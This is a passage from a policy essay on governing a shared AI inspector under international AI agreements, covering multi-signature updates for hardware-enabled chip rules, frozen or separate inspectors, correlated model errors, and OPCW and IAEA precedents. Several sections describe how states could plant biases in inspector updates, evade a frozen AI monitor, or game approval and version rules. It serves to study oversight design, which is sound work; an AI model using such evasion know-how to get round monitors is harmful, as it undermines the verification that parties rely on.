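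Some of the maintainer's freedom comes from disagreement among the parties it answers to. Suppose seven states differ over how much evidence the inspector should need before it reports a violation. Each prefers a different setting from 1 (very little) to 7 (a great deal), and likes other settings less the further they are from its own. If any four states can overrule the maintainer, only a setting of 4 is safe from being overruled, because a majority would gain by moving any other setting towards the middle. If overruling takes five states, the maintainer can pick anything from 3 to 5. If it takes all seven, the maintainer can pick anything from 1 to 7. Requiring consensus, which each state may want for its own protection, thus gives the maintainer the most freedom. This holds even if every state knows exactly what the maintainer has done.

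The threat of exposure is a weaker deterrent when the parties know too little to test the inspector well. Suppose a maintainer would gain *G* by favouring one party and would lose *L* if the others found out, which has probability *p*. The threat deters the maintainer only if *pL* is greater than *G*. In the earlier example of a biased update, a test on 1,000 of party D's own activities had about a 93 per cent chance of exposing the bias, so a penalty slightly larger than the gain would be enough. If the parties can't write realistic test cases or tell which answers are correct, *p* might be 5 per cent, and the penalty would have to exceed twenty times the gain, but the worst penalty an agreement can impose on a director is probably dismissal.

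Dismissal is also a weak threat if the outgoing team is as indispensable as the mine manager in Hart's example. The parties' own skills may fade while the maintainer does the work. Leicht's *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* raises a similar worry that relying on private verifiers could erode the public capacity for oversight. If a state closes its own testing office because the shared inspector works so well, it will find it harder to notice when the inspector's performance declines.

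To remedy this, the parties could keep a second team to test any update and take over if necessary, but it would be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers in frontier AI, and note that the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years. At industry rates, twenty engineers would cost $10 million to $60 million a year, which great powers could easily afford. Access is a harder problem than recruitment because the second team would need the weights, the reference data and the secret tests. If its members reported to one of the parties, that party could use the same material to practice evading the inspector.

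## The case for requiring several parties to approve each update

Parties that need a maintainer's skill but don't trust its judgement could let it prepare updates and keep the power to approve them. No update would take effect until several rivals had signed it. A maintainer that wanted to favour one party would then have to deceive or win over several others, each of which would be checking for bias against itself. But a party that can approve an update can also refuse to, and a party that is cheating may gain as much by blocking a repair to the inspector as by planting a bias in it.

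### Signed rules for AI chips

The most detailed plan of this kind concerns AI chips, not inspectors. It builds on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), the design in which Aarne and Petrie would place processors beside AI chips. A casing would reveal tampering or disable the chip in response, and the processor could, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size until the model had passed safety checks. Aarne and Petrie worked out how rival states could change such rules once the chips were in use. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, also describes updating the rules on chips through a secure channel under multilateral control.

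The basic version works like this:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the public keys of a few approvers, probably major states or blocs, in each processor.
2. The processor accepts an update only if every approver has signed it.
3. Each update has a limited lifetime, such as three months. If it runs out before a new one arrives, the device locks.
4. When the approvers can't agree on a new version, a majority of them can extend the lifetime of the current one.
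5. Once a device has installed an update, it refuses to return to an earlier version.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a companion volume, sets out the check for the general case, in which *k* out of *n* approvers must sign. The program computes the update's fingerprint. It ignores signatures from anyone not on the list of approvers and repeat signatures from the same approver. It tests the rest with the approvers' public keys and accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures.

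Requiring extra signatures adds very little overhead. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) describes a system in which a robot's manufacturer, its owner and a regulator must all sign new software before the robot installs it. Using three signatures instead of one enlarged the signed envelope from 457 to 1,200 bytes and made checking about two and a half times slower, which is acceptable because the robot checks the signatures only once per update.

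These signing rules would work for a shared inspector with almost no changes. An inspector would also be easier to introduce, because it could run in a few guarded rooms without changes to the chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to governing AI through hardware is getting chipmakers to take part, more than the technology.

However, when the rules on a chip expire, its owner can no longer use it, whereas when an inspector's version expires, the reports stop but the data centres keep running. Petrie and Aarne also point out that nobody has to force updates on a system that only attests, since each attestation shows which version produced it. An inspected party could install a new version of the inspector when it liked, and its rivals could disregard any report from an old one.

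### How many signatures to require

If an update needs *k* signatures out of *n*, any *k* approvers can impose a change and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. (Aarne and Petrie give the blocking share as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. Under 3 of 5, two refusals still leave three signatures.)

Suppose that someone has a 0.1 probability of having captured each of five approvers, independently of the others. If an update needs three approvals, the captor can impose a bad one by holding at least three approvers, which has a probability of 10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵, or about 0.0086. If an update needs all five approvals, the captor can block a good one by holding at least one approver, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41.

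| Signatures needed | Chance that captured approvers can impose a bad update | Chance that they can block a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

On these figures, requiring approval from three of five parties is more than ten times safer than relying on a sole approver against either danger. Requiring all five to approve nearly rules out an imposed update but makes obstruction likely. It is also slow, even when everyone is honest. If each approver has an 80 per cent chance of finishing its review within a month, at least three of the five will be ready in time 94 per cent of the time, but all five only 33 per cent.

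States may still insist on unanimity, because even if no approver has been captured, three could vote for an update that harms a fourth. Aarne and Petrie imagine a majority slowing down a type of chip used mainly by one state, perhaps to make that state share its technology. They expect every major state to demand a veto and smaller states to share one approver. They also see an argument for majority rule. A state that can't tell whether it will be in the majority or be its target might accept the risk to restrain whoever becomes too powerful.

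The number of approvals required can vary with the type of change. Petrie and Aarne suggest a large majority for replacing the whole system and a smaller one for altering a setting within an agreed range. For an inspector, the parties could then quickly change the size of data centre it examines, while a retrained model waited for fuller review. They would need to set the range carefully, since a small change to one number can exempt a whole class of sites.

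An update can also change who the approvers are. Three out of five approvers could therefore remove the other two, unless changing the list required more signatures than other changes. Davidad asks for a separate "quorum to change the quorum" in *flexHEG*, a talk that sets out a somewhat different specification for the same kind of hardware.

### When approvers share a weakness

The figures in the table assume that the approvers fail independently, but rivals that buy from the same suppliers may not. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance that an attacker corrupts a supplier all five rely on and so obtains all five signatures. The chance of a bad update is then about 2.8 per cent under 3 of 5 and 2.0 per cent under unanimity. Going from three signatures to five therefore cuts the risk by less than a third, compared with a factor of more than 800 without the shared supplier.

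Alliances can have a larger effect. If three of the five approvers are a great power and two states that always follow it, anyone who captures the great power has three signatures. If three signatures are enough to approve an update, the risk goes back to 10 per cent, the same as with one approver. The great power can also impose any update it wants without being captured. States outside an alliance may also give way to the same pressure from a country that supplies their chips or a company that employs people in all of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists capture by established AI firms among the dangers of centralised control over computing, and a firm with offices in five capitals can lobby five approvers.

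A theft in February 2025 showed that requiring several signatures does not always prevent theft. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion during what should have been a routine transfer between its own accounts. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, several employees had to sign each transfer, but they all used one outside platform, Safe{Wallet}, and the attackers had tricked one of its developers earlier that month. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that at least three people had to approve the transfer and that the attackers altered what the signers saw on their screens. The signers could have checked the details on the separate devices that held their keys, but they did not, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, which also notes that the FBI attributed the theft to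 North Korea's Lazarus Group.

The rightful signers used their own keys, so the thieves didn't need to steal one. Approvers would be in much the same position as those signers if they relied on the maintainer's summary of an inspector's update, or tested the update with software the maintainer supplied. Even if five governments had to sign, their approval might then depend on the honesty of one contractor.

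The signature method can be a shared weakness. *TALUS* (2026) presents a way for many organisations to produce one joint signature that a quantum computer could not forge, intended for valuable keys such as those that authorise firmware. Another researcher found two attacks on an earlier version that recover the secret key. Separate signatures made by different methods would not all fail at once. They would also show who had approved an update, whereas a joint signature looks like any other signature. In either case, the parties have to decide who looks after the keys, as the custodians of the internet's root key have had to. *Resourced Authority* (2026) treats whoever holds the key that signs a chip's licences as the true governing authority, regardless of who is formally in charge.

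Every party must also trust the device that counts the signatures. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each design and make a processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A country outside both blocs could then trust the result as long as the blocs didn't collude. They guess that duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. The increase would hardly matter for an inspector in a few rooms.

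### Refusing to sign

An approver with a veto can wait until the current version is about to expire and then demand concessions in return for its approval. With chips this is a serious threat, because every device locks if nobody yields. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which a state secretly learns to bypass the rules on its own chips and then refuses to sign any update, so that only other countries' chips stop working.

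Extensions remove much of this threat, depending on how many approvers must sign them. If one signature is enough, no approver can make demands of the others by refusing to sign, but any approver can keep an old version in use. If everyone must sign, any approver can again make such demands. A majority seems a reasonable compromise, although with only three approvers, two form a majority and could make demands of the third.

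A veto over repairs to an inspector is probably more dangerous than the threat of a shutdown. Suppose party A has found a way to evade the present version. The maintainer prepares a repair, and A declines to sign, saying it needs "more time for testing". The other four parties can either extend a version they believe is faulty or let it expire and have no inspector, and both outcomes suit A. This veto closely resembles the right of an inspected state, in arms control, to reject new inspection equipment.

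If A refuses to approve a repair, the other parties can respond outside the system. Aarne and Petrie found that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than one whose rules the chips enforce. A state that catches its rival cheating on a verification agreement can drop its own restraint at once, so the rival gains only a short lead. If chips enforce the rules, the honest side may remain bound by them while it looks for a way out. The other parties could treat A's refusal like a refusal to admit inspectors. But A may have an honest objection, such as that the repair would triple the false reports about its own laboratories, and the others can't easily tell this from an excuse.

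Aarne and Petrie also consider whether a veto might be desirable. If AI could endanger everyone, perhaps its development should continue only while every major power consents. This argument has some force for chips, since withholding a signature can stop development, but very little for an inspector, since development would continue without the signature, under an outdated inspector or none.

Requiring unanimity also slows new restrictions. None can take effect until the approver least worried about the risk signs it, and the more approvers there are, the less worried that approver is likely to be.

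A state can also cheat by signing twice. It publicly approves a stricter version, secretly signs an extension of the old one, and goes on using the old one in some of its data centres. This works if an extension needs only one signature or a few. Aarne and Petrie suggest three remedies:

- An extension could need many signatures, though this brings back some of the hostage problem.
- Chips could attest to the version they are running, though a state could pretend that the missing ones were lost in transit.
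- Each approver's key could sit inside a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. They leave the workings of this to further research.

A state can also exploit the timing of updates. If devices can return to an old version, a state can install the new rules, prove it has done so, and then go back. If they can't, a state can wait to update until its rivals have, and for a while it is the only one able to break the new rules.

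Both tricks are less useful against an inspector. An inspector exists to satisfy the other side, and each report carries the fingerprint of the version that produced it, so the other side can tell when a report comes from an old version. A party that installs an update late gains only the grace period the others allow, and the new version can check the stored records from those weeks.

### Limits on future updates

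Approvers would matter less if some updates were impossible. One proposal is a baseline ruleset, a permanent set of rules that a chip returns to when its current ones expire. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because it would always permit small computations, whatever the approvers wanted. No approver could then shut everything down by refusing to sign. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that nobody could repair a flaw in the baseline without the cooperation of the chips' owners. It is also hard to decide how much the baseline should permit, since a generous one leaves the approvers little to govern and a strict one is hardly better than a locked device. The series' first volume, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), describes its mechanisms as rough sketches that may not all be feasible.

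An inspector could fall back on checks that need no judgement, such as matching traffic fingerprints and comparing a model with the permitted list. These checks rarely need changing. If the approvers deadlocked over a retrained model, the parties would keep these checks and lose only the judgement of whether an output served a forbidden use. This seems better than extending a faulty version or stopping inspections, though it would still help a party whose violations only that judgement could catch.

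The parties might also want to limit which rules can be adopted later. Davidad's specification lets an update irreversibly narrow what later updates can do, so that governments can make promises they cannot break. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can state the most important promise, that no future rule will favour or harm a particular state, precisely enough for a machine to check. The biased update in the earlier four-party example illustrates the difficulty, because it could have achieved its tenfold increase in party D's false reports through a slight retraining on some feature of D's chips, without naming D.

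A more practical limit is a ratchet, under which rules can only loosen. On chips, the designers can achieve this by never forcing an update, since owners will install only versions that give them more freedom. But then nobody can close a loophole or respond to a newly discovered danger. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might be acceptable if the first rules were very strict, perhaps after a serious accident, and the approvers then permitted one type of work after another.

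An inspector could also have a ratchet that runs the original version beside the latest one and reports a violation only if both find one. No update could then produce an accusation that the original wouldn't have made, so a maintainer couldn't use one to increase the false reports about D. But an update could still make the inspector overlook A's violations, and every blind spot in the original would be permanent. If the inspector instead reported a violation whenever either version found one, updates couldn't hide violations that the original would have caught, but they could add false accusations. The parties can't have both protections and still correct both missed violations and false accusations.

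### What an approver has to know

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) designed a system in which officials sign rule updates on offline terminals that can stay switched off between uses, and which can require *M* of *N* signatures. They give a formal proof that even an extremely capable AI could not tamper with the signed rules, provided it can't attack the hardware. They also assume that people can write adequate rules. The parties approving an inspector's update can't assume that the update is adequate, because they have to decide whether it is.

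Each approver first has to know that the file it signs is the one its engineers examined. Engineers read source code, but a computer runs a compiled file that people can hardly read. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Each approver can therefore build the update in its own laboratory and compare the file's fingerprint with the others' results, whereas Bybit's employees relied on a shared supplier's screen.

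Model weights are harder to reproduce. Small rounding differences between machines accumulate, so training the same model twice seldom gives identical weights, and repeating the whole process may be very expensive. Petrie and Aarne describe a method of auditing AI developers that approvers could use on the maintainer. During training, the machine records fingerprints of its memory at random moments. The maintainer later hands over the full memory contents from those moments, with the code and data that led from each to the next, and auditors check that the code and data account for the changes. This can show that the weights came from the declared data, but not how the model will judge a case that wasn't in the data.

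Approvers also need to know that everyone has received the same update. A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't change or remove them without being found out. Software combines the fingerprints of the entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint remains. Someone who has that final fingerprint needs only about 20 other fingerprints to confirm that a given version is on a list of a million entries. If the inspector accepts only versions with such a proof, a state that signs a secret second version has to publish that version's fingerprint before it will run. The operator might still keep two lists and show each side a different one, so the parties have to compare their final fingerprints regularly.

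The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates that dates from 2009, divides the work of signing among separate sets of keys, so that a thief who steals one key can do limited damage. For an inspector the division might look like this:

| Keys | What they sign | What this would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of who holds the other keys | A thief appointing itself |
| Targets | The fingerprints of the approved model, instructions and thresholds | Files that nobody approved |
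| Snapshot | The list of versions that belong together | A new model running with old thresholds |
| Timestamp | A frequent, short-lived statement of which version is newest | Someone keeping a party on an old version without its knowledge |

Each set of keys can require several signatures, and all the keys except the timestamp key should stay offline. Replacing the root keys requires signatures from enough of the old holders and enough of the new ones. This keeps out a stranger with new keys, but a majority of insiders could still use the process against the rest. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the expiring statements the framework's most controversial feature, because they protect against a fairly narrow threat. That threat would be central to a shared inspector, since a cheat would often want an outdated version.

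The framework is limited because it assumes a single repository that users trust, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out. It ensures that users receive what the maintainer meant to send, so a biased update that the maintainer meant to send would pass all these checks. Approvers therefore also have to test how the new version behaves.

Each approver should have its own secret set of tests, because if they all used the same set, the maintainer could train the update to pass it. Suppose a hidden bias has a 30 per cent chance of showing up in any one approver's tests. The chance that at least one of five approvers will discover it is then 83 per cent. If approval must be unanimous, one discovery is enough to stop the update. If only three of the five must approve, and each goes only by its own results, at least three have to discover the bias to stop the update, and the chance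 of that is 16 per cent.

Majority approval therefore works well only if an approver that finds a problem can convince the others, which may be difficult. D is the party most likely to notice a bias against D, but the others may suspect it of wanting a weaker inspector, and its evidence consists of secret test cases that may describe its own sensitive work. D could bring the cases into a guarded room like the one in Cankaya's design, run both versions of the inspector on them there and release only the totals. The other parties would still have to believe that the cases were realistic and that D had labelled them correctly.

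A staged release would provide evidence from real cases. For a trial period, the new version would examine the same records as the old one, but only the old one's verdicts would count, and the parties would see how often the two versions disagreed about each party. In the earlier example, the update added nine false reports about D in a year, so a one-month trial would have nearly an even chance of showing none. Running both versions on a year of stored records would show about nine without a year's wait, so the parties should do this before any live trial.

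The parties could also let outsiders repeat the tests later. When they approved a version, they would publish fingerprints of the test cases and the recorded answers, and keep an exact copy of the inspector in escrow. They would release everything once the version was out of use. The inspector would have to always give the same answer to the same input. Public replay comes too late to stop a biased update, but it makes it more likely that a maintainer who planted the bias and an approver who signed without looking will eventually be exposed.

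This testing takes weeks, and some repairs are urgent. Davidad wants chips to be able to receive new rules about every ten minutes, so that governments can respond to an AI emergency. Approvers could sign that quickly, but they wouldn't have time to examine much. Expiry dates partly solve this problem. An emergency update might take effect with three of five signatures and lapse after two weeks unless all five parties had finished their tests and signed. The agreement would also have to prevent the same three from declaring a new emergency every two weeks.

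## The case for having no shared updates at all

If updates are how a maintainer or a group of approvers gains power, the parties could decide not to share any. They could freeze the inspector, so that any change requires a new agreement. Or each party could maintain its own inspector and compare verdicts with the others. But a frozen inspector gets easier to fool over time, and separate inspectors will sometimes disagree, so someone would have to decide between them.

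### Freezing the inspector

Freezing the inspector eliminates the maintainer's role, so nobody can demand a concession for making a repair or slip in a bias against one party once the agreement is running. The parties can also test the inspector far more thoroughly. States negotiating a frozen inspector could spend a year examining the one version they will use, while approvers who receive a new version every few months have only weeks to examine each one. An inspected party also knows that conduct that passes this year will pass next year.

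Whoever builds the original inspector can still plant a bias in it, and freezing the inspector makes that bias permanent. Freezing also doesn't settle cases the agreement didn't foresee. If the inspector misclassifies a new kind of chip, the parties have to negotiate a replacement, and a party that gains from the error can refuse. The residual rights that Grossman and Hart described pass from the maintainer to all the parties jointly, which in practice favours whichever party is happiest with the current inspector.

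Chemical weapons inspections show how a fixed standard goes out of date. Inspectors identify chemicals by comparing measurements of a sample with a database of about 5,000 compounds. OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, a leaflet from about 2014, warns that the database may lack the chemical a site is making, which is why the OPCW adds to it every year. In 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The OPCW's head announced only afterwards, in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), that his staff would propose adding the nerve agent to the database. Laboratories had already identified the agent, but an instrument that could only match samples against the old database would have missed it.

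A frozen AI inspector would probably decay faster, because anyone with a copy could practise evading it for years. Suppose that each year cheats learn to hide half of the violations that it could still recognise. In the earlier example, 3,000 random checks had a 95 per cent chance of catching a party that broke the rules in one record in a thousand. That chance would fall to 78 per cent after one year, 53 per cent after two and 31 per cent after three. The parties could compensate without updating the inspector by checking more records. After three years, they would need 24,000 checks to restore the 95 per cent chance. But extra checks would not help if a new method hid every violation of some kind.

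Decay is easiest to tolerate when the inspector measures something simple and physical. A device that fingerprints traffic, or a meter that records a building's power consumption, can do the same job for decades. But the implications of a measurement may change. A meter will still read ten megawatts correctly after developers learn to do with ten megawatts what used to take fifty. An agreement that limits power consumption would still work then, but one that treats power consumption as a sign of forbidden training would not.

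Freezing the inspector also makes sense for short agreements. If two states agree to pause some kind of training for a year, an inspector that was good at the start will probably still be adequate at the end. This works much like the expiring updates proposed for chips, but with unanimous approval and a longer interval. A cheating state can still block a better version, but the others can then let the agreement lapse, which would be harder if it had nine years left to run.

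### An inspector for each party

Rivals have usually preferred to do their own inspecting. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) used Uppsala University's arms control data to sort 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements by who did the checking. The parties inspected each other under 95 per cent of the bilateral mechanisms and 53 per cent of the multilateral ones. Bodies set up by the treaties ran another 26 per cent of those, and other outside bodies ran the remaining 21 per cent.

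Agreements gave institutional bodies only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms to run, but 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects another of cheating. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters most in adversarial cases. But the figures only count what states wrote into agreements, and don't measure whether states used those mechanisms or how well they worked. When the OPCW published its leaflet, it had carried out challenge inspections only as exercises.

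With separate AI inspectors, state A would run its own inspector on B's records, and B would run its own on A's. Each could retrain its inspector whenever it liked. But B's inspector would be reading A's secrets, and B could design a new version to smuggle some of them out. If A insists on examining each new version before it runs, A gains a veto over updates to the software that inspects it, and the two states would again be arguing about updates.

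A could let B update its inspector freely, without a veto, if the inspector could report very little. An inspector that answers yes or no about each of 3,000 records could leak up to 3,000 bits, enough for eleven 256-bit keys. One that gives a single yes or no for the whole batch can leak only one bit through its report, whatever its code does. But a bare "yes" would give other states little reason to believe B's accusation.

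Separate inspectors also suit a few strong states better than many weak ones. If twenty states all inspected one another, there would be 380 pairings of inspector and inspected, and most of the states could not build a good inspector. They would probably borrow one from a great power, whose engineers would control what the borrowers learned about everyone else.

### Requiring outputs to match

Rivals could instead run their separate systems side by side and act only when the outputs match. The paired chip processors described earlier, one from each bloc, lock the device if they disagree, so a backdoor in one is useless unless the other has it too. But something still has to compare the outputs, and both blocs must trust the casing that protects it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several casings, each made by a different bloc, and think redundancy is most feasible with only two blocs. Alternatively,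 each bloc could make the casing for the other's chips, which would give it a reason to build one that the other can't open.

Matching works well when there is only one right output, such as the fingerprint of a file, because any difference means a fault or sabotage. But two AI inspectors will differ on borderline cases even if neither has been sabotaged. If each is wrong on about 5 per cent of records and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 9.5 per cent, so a device that locked at every disagreement would hardly run.

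Some older systems that compare two programs have a safe response when the programs disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a control system for the Airbus A310's wing flaps that disconnects if its two programs differ by too much, since the crew can fly safely without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. An inspector has no equivalent safe response, because treating a disagreement as "no violation" would help a cheat, and treating it as a violation would let either side condemn the other.

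### Do separate inspectors make separate mistakes?

A second inspector adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it. The program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million further cases and compared its results with those of a well-tested reference program.

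Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more of them failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. The shared faults spanned both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. Some parts of the problem may have been harder for everyone.

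Advocates of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment had limits, since it used students and one small problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may help less than the assumption of independence implies, not that they are useless.

AI models make many of the same mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. The rate was 60 per cent across 71 models on one leaderboard, against 33 per cent by chance, and 42 per cent across 349 models on another, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and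 one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Taking a vote among models may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 models knew the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the 90.5 per cent scored by the best single model.

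A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging. If the errors of *N* equally good estimators have an average correlation *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models estimating unknown quantities, so 30 estimates are worth only 1.65 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, so the three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people worth about 1.9 to 2.5.

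Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, about two and a half times the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations. (With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.) No method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those problems right. A panel of inspectors would likewise miss any violation that every available inspector misses, and a cheat would search for such violations.

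Choosing models from different makers doesn't guarantee independence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), one of Google's Gemma models and a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), however, reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. But in the forecasting study, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. Independence seems to depend on the task and the model versions, so the parties would have to measure it on the inspectors' actual work.

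Partial independence can still be useful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which mixing models gave less than half the improvement expected from full independence.

All of these measurements concern honest mistakes. If A's engineers deliberately bias their inspector, B's is unlikely to have the same bias unless both were built from a model or dataset that someone has tampered with. Shared honest mistakes also make a deliberate bias easier to notice. Two inspectors that are each wrong about 5 per cent of records will disagree on 9.5 per cent of them if their errors are unrelated, but on only about 2.2 per cent if the correlation is 0.77. A biased update that makes them disagree on another 1 per cent of records is easier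 to spot in the second case. Separate inspectors are therefore probably a better defence against capture than against a cheat who has found a weakness common to both.

### Who settles a disagreement

Suppose A's inspector clears A and B's inspector accuses it. If a finding requires both inspectors to agree, A can block any finding against itself. If one inspector is enough, B can convict A alone. Adding a third inspector and deciding by majority vote would avoid both problems, but the third inspector would then decide every case on which the other two disagreed. That would be every case if A's inspector always cleared A and B's always accused it.

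The OPCW has long checked one laboratory's work against another's. Its inspectors divide a sample into eight portions, giving one to the inspected state, using two on site and setting aside five for outside laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample sent off site, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

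The pool includes laboratories from rival states. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including two each in the United States, Russia and China and one in Iran. Four were temporarily suspended. According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, a laboratory must keep passing the organisation's tests to receive real samples.

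The annex's rules on sampling don't let any one laboratory settle a disagreement over results. The OPCW's Secretariat compiles the results. If the report leaves uncertainties, the director-general asks the inspected state to clarify them. If that fails, he informs the Executive Council, which represents the member states. An unresolved technical disagreement therefore goes to a political body.

Disagreements between inspectors sometimes don't need to be resolved. After the sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, two laboratories tested the same samples from survivors. They found 93 and 100 per cent of the samples positive in one district, and 85 and 91 per cent in another, according to figures from the UN's report quoted in Qifa Nabki's *degrading discourse* (2013), a blog post. Even the lower figures were ample evidence of sarin. The United Nations (2013) investigators also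 had evidence from contaminated rockets, environmental samples and more than fifty interviews. AI inspectors could likewise disagree about many individual records without leaving much doubt about a large violation, though a disagreement about a single suspicious training run would be harder to settle.

After the Salisbury poisoning, the argument was about the people who had handled the samples. Four laboratories designated by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, had also found traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical that he linked to NATO arsenals. The OPCW's director-general replied that the laboratories had found a precursor of BZ in a control sample the OPCW had prepared to check their work, not in anything from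 Salisbury. *Novichok between opinion and fact* (Arms Control Law, 2018) recounts that Spiez could neither confirm nor deny Lavrov's claim because its contract with the OPCW required confidentiality. The OPCW also withholds the laboratories' full reports from member states to protect the laboratories' identities.

The OPCW's explanation is far more plausible than Lavrov's, but states that saw only the compiled results had to trust it about what each vial contained. Using several laboratories made those states less dependent on any one laboratory but more dependent on whoever distributed the samples and compiled the results. That body has real power, though less than a sole inspector would have. It can't easily invent a finding that several laboratories would have to support, but it can choose which laboratories to ask.

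Drawing lots would limit this power. Suppose that 5 of the 25 laboratories not under suspension would shade their results to please a certain state. Someone who could choose freely could always pick two of the five, but a lottery would pick two of them only about 3 per cent of the time. The parties to an AI agreement could choose a third inspector in the same way, after the first two had committed themselves by publishing a fingerprint of each verdict combined with a secret random number. (Without the random number, anyone could fingerprint "yes" and "no" and see which one matched.)

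Fingerprints could also help with disputes about control samples. Before sending out any cases, the organiser would publish a fingerprint of the list of controls and their correct answers, again with a secret random number. If a state later claimed that a control was real evidence, the organiser could reveal the list and prove that it had not made up the explanation afterwards.

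## Can reinterpretation alone shift power? The IAEA's State-level concept

Since 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has greatly changed how it judges whether states are keeping their promises not to build nuclear weapons, without rewriting its main agreements with them. Russia and Iran have complained that the change opened the agency's work to political use. The agency's defenders reply that its staff only began using authority they had always had.

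### Who inspects and who decides

The agency's Secretariat, a professional staff under a director general, carries out inspections and reports on them. The 35-state Board of Governors approves each inspection agreement and decides whether a state has broken its agreement. The General Conference, which represents all member states, passes resolutions on how the system should develop. So the Secretariat is the maintainer, and the states on the other two bodies are its principals.

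A state that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection. Every such agreement follows a model that member states negotiated in 1970 and 1971. Laura Rockwood, in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, points out that the model gives the agency "the right and the obligation" to ensure that safeguards cover all of a state's nuclear material. The negotiators had rejected a proposal to limit inspection to the material that a state reported. (Rockwood handled the legal side of safeguards at the IAEA until 2013, so she was partly defending her own work.)

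For the first 20 years, inspectors nevertheless concentrated on declared material, one facility at a time. They looked for undeclared production inside declared facilities but not elsewhere in the country. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 showed that this method could miss such programmes.

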